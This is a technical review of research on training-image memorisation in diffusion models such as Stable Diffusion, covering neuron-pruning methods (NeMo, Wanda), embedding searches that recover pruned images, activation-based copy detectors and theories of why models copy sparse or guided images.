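The evidence that Kandinsky has not learned to draw bird feeders is weaker. It generally failed to draw them in 250 attempts, but nobody in that study chose the starting noise or intervened on the model's activations. The results support the claim that Kandinsky rarely draws a bird feeder on request. To support the claim that it has not learned to, researchers would also need to try interventions in several layers, on both single units and combinations of units.

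Such a test needs two comparisons. The same interventions should work for an object the model is known to draw, since otherwise a failure may only mean that the method is poor. They should also fail for an object the model cannot have seen, because a search that adjusts enough numbers can produce an object the model never learned. If an intervention passes both checks and still produces no bird feeder, the most likely explanation is that the model never learned to draw one.

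## Can the memorisation of an image be traced to particular units?

Switching off about four neurons is often enough to stop Stable Diffusion v1.4 from copying a training photograph when it receives the photograph's caption. Hintersdorf and colleagues found this in 2024 and concluded that a few neurons, or even one, are often responsible for memorising an image. In 2026, Kowalczuk and colleagues, an overlapping team, showed that the photographs remain in the network. They switched off the neurons that the earlier method selects and still recovered nearly all the images by changing the input. The neurons help to start the copying when the model receives a particular caption, but the image must be stored elsewhere.

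### How a prompt enters the model

The search for these neurons covers only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt affects the picture. The text embedding $y$ has one vector for each piece of the prompt, called a token, and the half-finished picture is also a set of vectors $z$, one for each location. A cross-attention layer multiplies both by learned weights to get queries $Q=zW_Q$, keys $K=yW_K$ and values $V=yW_V$, and combines them as

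$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is a scaling factor and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets at each location, and the values determine what the token contributes there.

Suppose the scores at one location are 0 for "church" and 2.2 for "tree". Softmax turns them into weights of 0.1 and 0.9. If a neuron in the value layer has an activation of 0.2 for "church" and 2 for "tree", its output at that location is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.82. Zeroing this neuron makes its output 0 everywhere and leaves the other neurons in the layer unchanged. Zeroing a neuron in the key layer would instead change the scores, and so the weights on all the tokens.

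This makes value neurons easier to study one at a time. To check that these neurons affect copying, Hintersdorf and colleagues zeroed whole layers for 100 memorised prompts. Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers: six in the part of the network that shrinks the picture, one in the middle, and nine in the part that enlarges it. Zeroing the first or seventh value layer reduced copying most, while zeroing those in the enlarging part had hardly any effect. Zeroing some key layers also affected copying, but the picture then often no longer matched the prompt. The researchers therefore searched only the first seven value layers.

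### How NeMo selects neurons

The NeMo method works on one memorised prompt at a time. Generating finished pictures after every change would be slow, so it measures memorisation from the first denoising step. The result of this step depends heavily on the random starting noise when the prompt is ordinary, but with a memorised prompt it already shows traces of the same picture whatever the noise.

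For a prompt $y$ and starting noise $x_T$, NeMo computes the difference $\delta=\epsilon_\theta(x_T,T,y)-x_T$, where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise. It does this for ten random starts and compares the resulting differences using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. The memorisation score is the highest similarity between any two of these differences. The score averaged 0.358 on 50,000 ordinary prompts. NeMo treats a prompt as memorised if its score is above 0.428, which is one standard deviation above that average.

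The search then has four steps:

1. For each neuron, compute $z=(a-\mu)/\sigma$, where $a$ is its average absolute activation on the memorised prompt, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of this quantity on ordinary prompts.
2. Switch off every neuron whose $z$ is more than 5 above or below zero. If the memorisation score is still too high, lower this cut-off by 0.25 and try again, each time also adding one more of the most active neurons in each layer.
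3. Once the score is low enough, switch the selected neurons back on one layer at a time. If the score stays low, drop that layer's neurons from the list.
4. Do the same for each remaining neuron individually.

The method includes the most active neurons because some neurons vary so much on ordinary prompts that even a very high activation would not count as an outlier. Steps 3 and 4 shorten the median list from 26.5 neurons to 4 for verbatim copies, and from 674.5 to 21 for template copies.

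NeMo can return a short list even when many neurons take part in the copying. Suppose an image appears only if neurons A and B are both active, so switching off either one prevents it. NeMo starts with both off and turns A back on. The score stays low because B is still off, so NeMo drops A from the list and reports only B. When NeMo traces an image to one neuron, switching off that neuron is enough to stop the copying, but others may be just as necessary.

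### What the selected neurons do

Hintersdorf and colleagues applied NeMo to 500 prompts already known to be memorised. They classed a prompt as verbatim if at least one of ten generated pictures had an SSCD score above 0.7 against the training image, and as template otherwise. Kowalczuk and colleagues used the same kind of list and counted 112 verbatim and 388 template images.

For the verbatim prompts, switching off the selected neurons lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 0.80. Switching off one neuron was enough for 28 prompts, and five or fewer were enough for two-thirds. Halving the selected neurons' activations instead of switching them off lowered the similarity only to 0.62.

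NeMo selected no neurons for 442 of 500 ordinary prompts, which were not tied to memorised images. For the other 58, it selected a median of 62 neurons, so a long list is not by itself a sign of memorisation. Switching off up to 750 of the flagged neurons did not noticeably worsen the quality of pictures made from ordinary captions.

The template results are harder to interpret. About a third of these prompts needed 50 or more neurons switched off to stop the copying, and for a few, switching off over 100 was not enough. Similarity to the training image could not be used to measure the effect, because it was 0.04 before the intervention and 0.05 after. The researchers instead compared the pictures made with the neurons on and off. These were very different (similarity 0.05), while switching off random neurons changed almost nothing (0.997). But a large change in the picture does not establish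 that the copied part is gone.

In *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that cross-attention weights can indicate which part of a generated picture was copied from a training image. The token that marks the end of the prompt normally gets very little weight in the last denoising step, but in memorised pictures it gets far more, particularly at the locations that match the training image. The pattern held across 9,600 pictures from 300 memorised and 300 ordinary prompts, and finding it requires no access to the training data. The method does not identify any units, but it could show whether switching off a set of neurons removes the copied region or only changes what surrounds it.

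### The neuron linked to people

Neurons 25 and 221 in the first value layer account for 17% of the verbatim prompts, or about 19 images. Hintersdorf and colleagues associate neuron 25 with depicting people and neuron 221 with podcast covers. When only neuron 25 was switched off, several prompts that had always returned the same training photograph produced varied pictures.

Researchers looking for concepts might have called neuron 25 a person neuron and taken it as evidence that the model had learned the category, while researchers looking for copies might have called it a memorisation neuron. Both descriptions could be true, since memorised photographs of people may depend on a neuron that the model uses for people in general.

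The neuron is labelled "people" because the memorised prompts it affects all depict people. This doesn't show whether the neuron also matters for ordinary pictures of people. It might respond to something narrower, such as a caption style that these photographs share.

Other experiments in the study suggest that the neuron is not essential for drawing people. Blocking the neurons that NeMo flagged most often barely changed the outputs of the cross-attention layers on 500 ordinary prompts. The quality tests used captions from COCO, whose everyday photographs often show people. But both results are averages, which could hide an effect on some pictures, and other neurons may compensate for a blocked one. A direct test would switch off neuron 25 alone and count the people in new pictures, as Bau and colleagues counted trees.

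Neuron 25 is unlikely to contain the several detailed photographs it helps to produce, because it has too few weights. A value neuron in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 768 incoming weights, one for each number in a token's vector, while the model's compressed version of a single picture has 16,384 numbers. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. If so, the photographs should still be in the network when the neurons are off.

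### Bringing the images back

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested this for NeMo and for Wanda, a pruning method that other researchers had developed for language models and Chavhan and colleagues applied to memorised images. Wanda removes individual weights rather than whole neurons. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activations that reach it:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\|a_j\|.$$

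A small weight can score highly if its input is very active. Wanda compares the weights' scores on memorised prompts with their scores on an empty prompt and sets the top 1% of weights to zero. It works on the feed-forward layers, which further process the picture's vectors within the same blocks as the attention layers.

After pruning, the researchers searched for a text embedding that would bring the image back. They started from the embedding of the original caption and repeatedly adjusted it by

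$$y\leftarrow y-\eta\,\nabla_y\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t,y)\big\|^2,$$

where $x_t$ is the memorised image with noise $\epsilon$ added, $\theta'$ stands for the pruned weights and $\eta$ sets the step size. This is the ordinary training loss, but the search changes the input and leaves the weights alone. Each step uses fresh noise, so the final embedding has to work from any starting point. The researchers stopped after 50 steps and counted an image as reproducible if at least one of ten pictures scored above 0.7 on SSCD.

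| Model | Pruning | Reproducible from the caption | Reproducible from an optimised embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | NeMo | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0 | Wanda | 0.00 | 0.53 |

Even before the search, NeMo worked less well here than in the original study. With the original captions, the similarity score after pruning v1.4 was 0.33 rather than 0.09, and the pruned model could still reproduce a fifth of the images.

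The test on v2.0 covers only 32 images that passed a check for clear memorisation, and the researchers had to strengthen NeMo's settings before it suppressed them. The test is still useful because Hintersdorf and colleagues had found no properly memorised prompts in that model. Most of the evidence comes from v1.4, the only model for which Kowalczuk and colleagues could find a comprehensive public list of memorised prompts.

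Some template images could also still be reproduced after pruning. The researchers scored the foreground of each picture separately and found that no template images were reproducible from their captions after either kind of pruning. With optimised embeddings, 35% were reproducible after NeMo and 24% after Wanda, compared with 7% of ordinary images.

An optimised embedding may not correspond to any text. When the researchers instead used an existing method to search for text prompts, they recovered no memorised images from the pruned models. Pruning may therefore give some protection when users can only type prompts, but it gives much less when a company publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then feed in an embedding directly.

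### Could the embedding itself carry the image?

A text embedding in Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 59,136 numbers, over three times as many as the compressed picture it helps to produce. A long enough search might therefore find an embedding that describes the photograph in enough detail for the pruned model to reproduce it, even if the model no longer stores any of it.

The search can recover images the model has not memorised. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps on 100 ordinary photographs from COCO, and the model reproduced all of them with scores above 0.7. Recovering an image is therefore evidence of memorisation only if the search is much easier than it would be for an image the model had not memorised.

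The researchers compared the two cases after different numbers of steps, and the table gives the share of images that were reproducible. Its figures at 50 steps differ by a percentage point or two from some of the paper's main results.

| Steps | Memorised, after NeMo | Memorised, after Wanda | Not memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
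| 50 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

For NeMo, this answers the objection, because a single step recovers nearly three-quarters of the images, and it is hard to see how one small adjustment to a caption's embedding could describe a whole photograph. Recovery also does not depend on starting from the caption. One step from random numbers recovers nothing, but 50 steps again recover 99% of the images.

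The evidence is less clear for Wanda, because the search takes longer and the recovered pictures are less exact, with a score of 0.76 compared with 0.91 for NeMo. Wanda may have damaged what the model stored, so that the embedding supplies some of the missing detail. Still, Wanda's 73% is far above the 2% for images that were not memorised, so the pruned model must retain a good deal of information about these photographs.

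Two further comparisons support this reading. Images that the model had generated from ordinary captions took about 200 steps to reproduce, so being easy for the model to generate does not explain why memorised images can be reproduced so quickly. The researchers also capped the overall size of the embedding at the smallest value they could find for any real text. Memorised images could still be reproduced after 50 steps, even from pruned models, while other images took 10,000.

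### Do different triggers use the same neurons?

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation in these models is not local. For one memorised image, they started the search from 100 random embeddings. All 100 runs reproduced the image, and the final embeddings stayed close to their starting points, so they remained widely scattered. Starting from the captions of 100 ordinary images gave a similar result.

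They then held the starting noise fixed and measured how much the network's activations differed between these 100 triggers during the first denoising step. The activations differed about as much as they did between the captions of 100 different memorised images in the layers that NeMo searches, and slightly less in the layers that Wanda prunes.

The finding about NeMo's layers is less informative than it looks, because value activations are $yW_V$, the embedding multiplied by fixed weights. Embeddings that are far apart will almost always give different activations there, so the result would probably be the same wherever the image was stored. The researchers also found large differences in other kinds of layer, including ones that do not process the text directly, which is better evidence that the triggers work through different activity.

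Each method also selected different weights for different triggers. The researchers measured the agreement between two triggers as the intersection over union of the weights selected for each. For Wanda, agreement was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. However, the measure counts two empty selections as perfect agreement, and NeMo never selected any neurons in three of the seven layers.

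These values are higher than expected by chance, since two random selections of 1% of the weights would have an agreement of only about 0.005. But the selections for triggers of the same image agreed about as much as those for captions of different images, so what the selected weights have in common does not seem to be specific to the photograph.

Repeating NeMo did not stop the model from reproducing the images. After each round of pruning, the researchers found new embeddings that brought the images back, ran NeMo on those, and pruned again. After four rounds, none of the images appeared from the inputs NeMo had just been run on, but new embeddings still recovered at least 99% of them in every round. In some cases, NeMo could no longer find any neurons to remove, even though the model could still reproduce the image.

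### Triggering an image and storing it

A toy network shows why these results are possible, and also what they leave open. Suppose a later layer stores a photograph $X$ and displays it whenever

$$v_1+v_2\ge 1,$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the activations of two value neurons. The embedding has two numbers, $y=(y_1,y_2)$, and each neuron copies one of them, so $v_1=y_1$ and $v_2=y_2$. The photograph's caption has the embedding $(1,0)$.

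With this caption, neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is not. Switching off neuron 1 makes the sum 0, and the photograph disappears. NeMo would correctly report that switching off one neuron is enough to stop the copying. But the embedding $(0,1)$ brings the photograph back through neuron 2, and NeMo would then select neuron 2. The two triggers differ in their embeddings, the activations they cause and the neurons NeMo selects, even though $X$ stays in the same place.

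Ablation under one prompt finds what triggers an output, which may not be where the network stores it. Hintersdorf and colleagues report that adding four random tokens to the captions lowered the similarity to the training images to 0.09, the same as switching off the selected neurons. Changing the captions had this effect even though they do not contain the images.

The toy network also limits what Kowalczuk and colleagues can conclude. They show that the image is not stored only in the units that NeMo and Wanda select, but it could still be stored in a small set of weights elsewhere, with many routes leading to it. They acknowledge that they examined only certain layers and that others might show signs of locality. They also suggest that triggers are so common because an input may only need to steer the network roughly towards the "spiky" activations that Zhang and colleagues found memorised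 images produce.

Some evidence suggests that memorised images are not stored in a few neurons in the convolutional layers, which build the picture from local filters. Hintersdorf and colleagues switched off a random half of the neurons in individual convolutional layers in the part of the network that reduces resolution. This degraded the pictures but did not stop the copying. If a memorised image depended on a few neurons in one of those layers, switching off half the layer should usually have disrupted the copying. The test does not rule out that a few neurons store the image but have backups, or that they are in another part of the network.

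The tree experiments have a milder version of the same problem. Bau and colleagues switched off tree units over thousands of random inputs, so their result does not depend on a single trigger. But it covers only the kind of input that the generator normally receives, and an optimised input might still produce trees through other units. Finding where a generator stores trees would require showing that, with certain units off, no optimised input produces trees but the generator can still produce other objects.

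### Removing the image from the whole model

Pruning can make a memorised image unrecoverable if it removes enough weights. When Kowalczuk and colleagues raised the share of weights pruned by Wanda from 1% to 10%, optimised embeddings recovered only 1% of the verbatim images. But the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, rose from 16.86 to 37.34. Pictures made from paraphrases of the memorised captions also became much worse and matched their prompts less well. Pruning on this scale damages what the model has learned about the subjects of the photographs, so it does not isolate the memorised photographs.

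The researchers had more success by adjusting all the model's weights. They first generated substitute pictures from the memorised captions, with pruning in place to prevent exact copies. They then searched for embeddings that recovered each memorised image and trained the model to draw the substitutes from those embeddings instead. The loss for this part was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(\tilde{x}_t,t,y_{\text{adv}})\big\|^2,$$

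where $\tilde{x}_t$ is a substitute picture with noise added and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is an embedding that triggers the memorised image. They added the ordinary training loss on other images so that the model would keep its general abilities.

After five passes through the memorised images, a 50-step search recovered 2% of them from v1.4 and 6% from v2.0. The Fréchet Inception Distance of v1.4 improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. The same search still recovered at least 97% of the images when the models were edited with methods designed to remove whole concepts.

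Calling some of these images "removed" may be too strong, because the result depends on how hard someone searches for them. When the researchers searched v1.4 for 100 steps from random embeddings, they recovered 29%, well above the 8% of ordinary images that could be reproduced in as many steps. Training against 100-step embeddings from the start lowered the recovery rate to 5%.

Kowalczuk and colleagues take the success of this method as evidence that memorisation is spread through the model. This evidence is weak, because changing every weight would also remove an image stored in only a few weights. Their failed attempt with a more restricted kind of fine-tuning is better evidence, though it might have failed for other reasons.

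### Memorised images in add-on weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a restricted kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights $W_*$ unchanged and adds a small update $\Delta W$. People often use it to teach a model a new style or character from a few pictures, and the update can memorise those pictures. In *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that much of the memorised content in such updates can be separated from the rest.

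They break each update into a sum of simple parts,

$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where each part responds to one input direction $v_i$ and produces one output direction $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. They then measure how well each part aligns with the main directions of the original weights:

$$a_i=\|P_Lu_i\|^2\,\|P_Rv_i\|^2.$$

Here $P_L$ and $P_R$ keep only the component of each vector that lies in the $K$ strongest output and input directions of $W_*$, respectively. For a layer with $m$ outputs and $n$ inputs, random directions would score $K^2/(mn)$ on average, which is 0.01 when $m=n=1{,}000$ and $K=100$. A part would score 0.25 if half of each vector's squared length lay in these strongest directions.

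The researchers tested whether this separates memorised content by training updates on data that included 50 images repeated 50 times each. Keeping only the parts of each update that scored at least as high as random directions reduced similarity to the repeated images to the level of the original model. Keeping only the other parts preserved the copying and made the pictures worse. The results were consistent across a set of Pokémon pictures and a set of celebrity faces.

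This is a kind of localisation, but the parts are not units. Each part can involve every neuron in a layer, so a search through single neurons could miss it. The setting also makes localisation easier. Fine-tuning changed nothing but the update, so anything the model memorised during fine-tuning must depend on it. In a base model, the same weights hold the memorised images and everything else.

The separation is also incomplete. In a broader comparison using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the Pokémon pictures, removing the poorly aligned parts lowered the SSCD score from 0.76 to 0.54. The lower score could again mean that the usual prompts no longer trigger the images. Searching for embeddings that bring them back would help show whether the filtered update still contains them.

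## Do memorised and novel images activate the units differently?

In Stable Diffusion v1.4, a memorised picture tends to produce very high activations in a few channels of a layer, while the activation for a new picture is spread over more channels. Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern spiky and the second balanced. They can usually tell memorised pictures from new ones by the pattern alone, without knowing what any particular unit represents.

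### One unit for each stored image

They derived this idea from their two-layer denoiser, with hidden activations $h(x)=[W_1^{\top}x]_+$ and output $W_2h(x)$. Each hidden unit takes the inner product of the noisy picture $x$ with one column of $W_1$. If the inner product is positive, the unit adds the corresponding column of $W_2$, multiplied by the inner product, to the output.

Suppose there are $n$ training images and at least $n$ hidden units. Under conditions described below, the training loss has a local minimum where $W_1=W_2$, the first $n$ columns are the training images multiplied by scaling factors $r_i$, and any remaining columns are zero. The scaling factors are

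$$r_i=\sqrt{\frac{\|x_i\|^2-n\lambda}{\|x_i\|^4+\sigma^2\|x_i\|^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without weight decay, the average loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{\sigma^2\|x_i\|^2}{\sigma^2+\|x_i\|^2}.$$

For images of norm 1 (the squares of each image's numbers add up to 1), with noise of 0.2 and no weight decay, the scaling factor is $\sqrt{1/1.04}$, or about 0.98, and the loss is 0.04/1.04, or about 0.0385. When the network receives a noisy version of a stored image, that image's own unit has an activation of about 0.98, and the network outputs about 0.96 times the stored image. The other units have a negative match with this input, so their activations are zero.

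A network with far fewer units than images cannot give every image its own unit. When the data fall into separate clusters, each cluster can instead have a block of units whose weights store the cluster's average and main directions of variation. An image from that cluster activates only the units in its block.

If the block has 25 units and the cluster's average image has norm 1, that image gives each unit an activation of about 0.2. The activations are equal because the proof chooses a rotation of the columns that makes them so. Other rotations give the same loss as long as the right units stay on, so the theory's prediction of which units respond is firmer than its prediction of how evenly they respond.

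If trees formed a cluster, every unit in the cluster's block would track trees. This loosely resembles Bau and colleagues' dining room generator, where 31 units in one layer matched tables or their parts.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires any two stored images, or the averages of any two clusters, to have a negative inner product. Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 cannot meet this condition, because their inner products are never negative. The pixel values would first have to be shifted to lie around zero.

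Even then, a large set of images cannot all point strongly away from each other. If the cosine between every pair of $n$ images is at most $\beta$, then $\beta$ must be at least $-1/(n-1)$. This limit is −0.25 for five images but about −0.001 for 1,000. The theorem's solution is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the separation between images, so the theorem guarantees little for thousands of separately stored images unless the noise is tiny.

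Zhang and colleagues tested the memorising case on five celebrity faces that they chose because they were well separated, and the network's columns came to look like those faces. When the images overlapped, the network instead learned something closer to a set of perpendicular directions from which it could rebuild the training images. A column could then mix several photographs, and a stored photograph could activate several units.

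The theorem also describes only a local minimum at one fixed noise level, and other solutions copy just as well with a smaller spike in activation. For example, two units could each store the same image at $1/\sqrt{2}$ of the original scale. Each would have an activation of about 0.69 instead of 0.98, and the output would be the same. In practice, three common training algorithms all reached the solution with one unit per image. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the tendency of such algorithms to find sparse solutions.

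### Detecting copies by their activations

The test of this idea on real models adds a little noise ($\sigma\approx0.17$) to a finished picture and passes it through the network without a prompt. At one layer, the test records each channel's highest activation anywhere in the picture. The measure of spikiness is the standard deviation of these values across channels.

Standard deviation is an imperfect measure of concentration because it also grows with the overall size of the activations. They also tried the ratio $\ell_4/\ell_2$, where $\ell_p=(\sum_i |h_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which depends only on how the activation is distributed across the units. The table compares the two measures on invented activations for 100 units.

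| Active units | Standard deviation | $\ell_4/\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit at 10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 25 units at 2 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| 25 units at 4 | 1.73 | 0.45 |

The last pattern has the highest standard deviation even though it is spread over 25 units. In the real models, the ratio separated memorised from novel pictures about as well as the standard deviation did, so the activations probably differ in more than size.

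Zhang and colleagues compared their detector with four others on Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 memorised and 500 novel pictures. The AUROC in the next table is the probability that a random memorised picture scores higher than a random novel one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector uses | Needs the prompt? | AUROC | Copies found at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikiness | No | 0.987 | 96.1% |
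| Size of the prompt's effect on the prediction | Yes | 0.986 | 96.1% |
| NeMo's method | Yes | 0.957 | 50.0% |
| Geometry of the model's output around the picture | No | 0.956 | 91.5% |
| Repeated outputs | Yes | 0.498 | 2.0% |

Spikiness therefore performs as well as the best method that uses the prompt and takes half as long, at 0.067 seconds per picture. NeMo's method is faster still, at 0.009 seconds.

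The advantage is larger in models without text prompts, where the only comparison was with the geometric method. On DiT, a transformer-based diffusion model trained on part of the ImageNet photo collection, spikiness detected 91.2% of copies at the same false alarm rate, against 52.8% for the geometric method. On EDM, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the figures were 98.4% and 1.3%.

These tests were easier than real use would be. For DiT and EDM, the researchers counted pictures with an SSCD score above 0.9 as memorised and those below 0.5 as novel, and left out the rest. They had also duplicated some of EDM's training images to encourage copying.

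Copies are also much rarer in ordinary use than in a test set that is half copies. The search in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* found that one caption in 3,200 produced copies. If copies were that rare among the pictures being checked, the detector would raise about 33 false alarms for each copy it found, even with the accuracy measured on Stable Diffusion.

Spiky activations also do not show that the model trained on a particular picture. The memorising two-layer network produced them even for faces it had never seen, because its units could only compare new faces with stored ones. Its outputs resembled the training data and lost details of the new faces. A spiky response to a photograph may therefore mean only that the model handles similar pictures by recalling stored ones.

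### Memorised pictures resist steering

Zhang and colleagues also steered pictures towards a style by adding $av$ to the activations $h$, where $v$ is the average activation over pictures in that style and $a$ sets the strength. In Stable Diffusion v1.4, they computed $v$ from 100 generated pictures and applied the change during the last 20 of 40 denoising steps.

As $a$ increased, novel pictures took on the new style gradually, while memorised pictures changed little until $a$ passed some threshold and then changed abruptly. The difference remained when the researchers steered only one layer. The evidence is a set of example pictures rather than a measured rate, so it is unclear how reliably steering would identify a memorised picture.

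The researchers present this as a prediction of their theory, but the two-layer network does not predict it for a single denoising step. The step after the hidden units is linear, so

$$W_2(h+av)=W_2h+aW_2v.$$

The added term is the same for memorised and novel pictures, so the resistance more likely arises over many steps. After a small change, the picture still matches the stored image best, and the next step moves it back towards that image. A larger change can activate other units and lead to a different picture.

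Steering could help test whether a generator copies its trees, but the choice of direction matters. In the hand-built generator that only stores trees, lowering the switch from 1 to 0.5 makes a tree half transparent, so the response is smooth even though the tree is a copy. Steering towards autumn leaves or a different trunk would be a better test, because the stored tree has no such variations.

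### Copying where the data are sparse

A model may copy training images in some regions of its data and generalise in others. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, propose that it copies where training images have few neighbours.

For a given point in the space of possible pictures, let $p$ be the probability that a random picture from the data distribution falls within a fixed distance of it. With $P$ training images, the expected number near the point is $Pp$, and the chance that there are none is $(1-p)^P$. If $P$ is 10,000 and $p$ is 1 in 1,000, about ten training images lie nearby, and the model can interpolate between them. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that none do. Any training image that falls in such a region will probably have no others nearby.

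The theory makes this precise for images with a very large number of dimensions $N$. Writing $P=e^{\alpha N}$ and $p\approx e^{\nu N}$, it predicts memorisation when $\nu<-\alpha$, so the expected number of neighbours shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows. The derivation treats the diffusion model as a denoiser that can only reproduce training images, and it simplifies how each training image influences its surroundings. Merger and Goldt therefore test whether the general trend holds in trained networks, not whether the exact threshold does.

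The researchers trained convolutional diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and on small greyscale versions of the celebrity faces in CelebA. Each model generated 4,000 pictures. They measured how sparse the data were around each training image by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. They usually counted a generated picture as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image, $d_1$, was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest, $d_2$.

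When trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the model produced both copies and new pictures, and copying was more common around isolated training images. With more training data, copying became rarer and depended less on how isolated the training images were. The change was gradual, unlike the sharp transition in the theory. The results for faces showed the same pattern.

The model also copied some categories more than others. Photographs of aeroplanes and ships are more alike than those of cars and trucks, probably because many have blue backgrounds, and the model copied them less. About 5% of the faces wore hats. These pictures were more varied than those without hats, and the model copied them more often. So the model does not necessarily learn a more varied category better. If a category has too few examples for its variety, each example is more isolated and easier to copy.

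The study's method of counting copies probably exaggerates the trend. Suppose two generated pictures each differ from their nearest training image by a distance of 2. In a sparse region where the second-nearest training image is 10 away, the ratio is 0.2 and the picture counts as a copy. In a dense region where that distance is 5, the ratio is 0.4 and the picture does not count, although it is just as close to its nearest training image. Merger and Goldt also measured $\log(d_2/d_1)$ for held-out photographs and found that it barely changed with sparsity. This rules out some effects of the spacing between images, but it does not fully resolve the problem, because held-out photographs are not close reproductions of training images.

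The theory is consistent with the finding that duplicated images are the easiest to extract from Stable Diffusion if coverage means the number of different images nearby. A photograph that appears 100 times has 99 neighbours at zero distance, but they give the model nothing new to interpolate between, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat them as a cluster with no variation. A study of duplicated data would need a different measure of copying, because an exact duplicate makes $d_1$ and $d_2$ equal, so even a perfect copy would not count as copying.

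This suggests that the answer for the church generator could differ between kinds of tree. The generator might draw new versions of common leafy trees but copy the only palm in its training set. Averaging the effect of a set of tree units over thousands of pictures would hide this difference.

### How a caption starts the copying

Merger and Goldt suggest that a caption can leave an image more isolated, with fewer neighbours, because a prompt in effect limits the model to the training images that match it. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) explains how this could lead the model to copy the image during generation.

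Their explanation centres on classifier-free guidance, a standard method that makes pictures follow their prompts more closely. At each step, the model estimates the finished picture once with the prompt, giving $\hat{x}_c$, and once without it, giving $\hat{x}_\emptyset$. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{x}_g=\hat{x}_\emptyset+g(\hat{x}_c-\hat{x}_\emptyset).$$

The experiments use $g=7.5$. At the first step there is only noise, so the estimate without a prompt is close to the average training image $\mu$. When the prompt is a memorised caption, the estimate with the prompt is already close to the training image $x^*$. The guided estimate is therefore about $\mu+g(x^*-\mu)$. If one of the numbers describing the image is 0.5 on average and 0.6 in the training image, the guided estimate is 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25, which overshoots the training image's 0.6.

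This pushes the half-finished picture towards the training image. At the next step, the estimate without a prompt starts from that altered picture, so it begins to move towards the same image. In a simplified model by Kim and colleagues, the gap between the estimates with and without a prompt first widens and then closes. Suppose that the training image initially has a probability of 50% with the caption and 0.1% without it. As the picture comes to resemble the training image, these probabilities might rise to 97% with the caption and 3% without it, and later to nearly 100% and 96%.

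The researchers tested this in Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 446 captions, 135 of which produced at least one copy in 20 attempts. For the memorised captions, the first prompted estimate was closer to the training image, and the distance fell sharply over the next few steps. For the others, the typical distance increased. The gap between the two estimates also rose early and then fell, which is consistent with the simplified model. In earlier experiments, images generated without guidance were less similar to the training images but also of lower quality.

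This account helps explain why switching off a few neurons that process the prompt can stop the copying. Kim and colleagues interpret NeMo's intervention as disrupting the prompted estimate that supplies the training image at the start. The spikiness test uses no prompt and examines a finished picture with only a little noise, so it measures something different. The spiking channels might help reproduce the stored image, or might only respond once the image is nearly complete.

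Switching those channels off would help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could then search for new text embeddings that bring the memorised image back, as Kowalczuk and colleagues did after pruning. If the search failed but the model could still draw other pictures well, that would suggest the channels help produce the copy.

### Is a single-unit response a sign of copying?

In the two-layer denoiser, a picture that activates only one unit suggests that the model may not have learned the picture's category. That unit can only add one fixed column to the output, at varying strength, so it cannot produce two different trees. The column might hold a training photograph or an average of several, but neither would give the variety that learning a category requires.

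This argument does not apply to deeper generators, where later layers can turn the same activation into many different objects. The 20 door units in the church generator produced different doors on different walls, and a single unit could in principle do the same.

Suppose a layer has 100 units, one for each of 100 categories, and later layers use other information to decide what each object looks like. A picture of a tree would activate only the tree unit, so the pattern would be as spiky as the one for a stored photograph, even though the generator might be able to draw many new trees. Spikiness measures how many units respond to one picture. To tell a unit that represents a category from one that stores a single image, researchers also need to know how many different pictures activate the unit.

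Researchers could start by generating images from many prompts and random seeds, collecting those that activate the unit most, and checking how much they vary. They could also compare each of these images with the training data, because a unit that responds to several memorised photographs could otherwise be mistaken for one that responds to a varied category.

The next step would be to hold the unit at a high value while changing the activations of other units. A tree that keeps the same branches in every scene is probably a copy, while one that changes to suit its surroundings is better evidence that the unit represents a category. This test can give the wrong result if the unit works only in combination with others, because changing their activations could remove a memorised tree.

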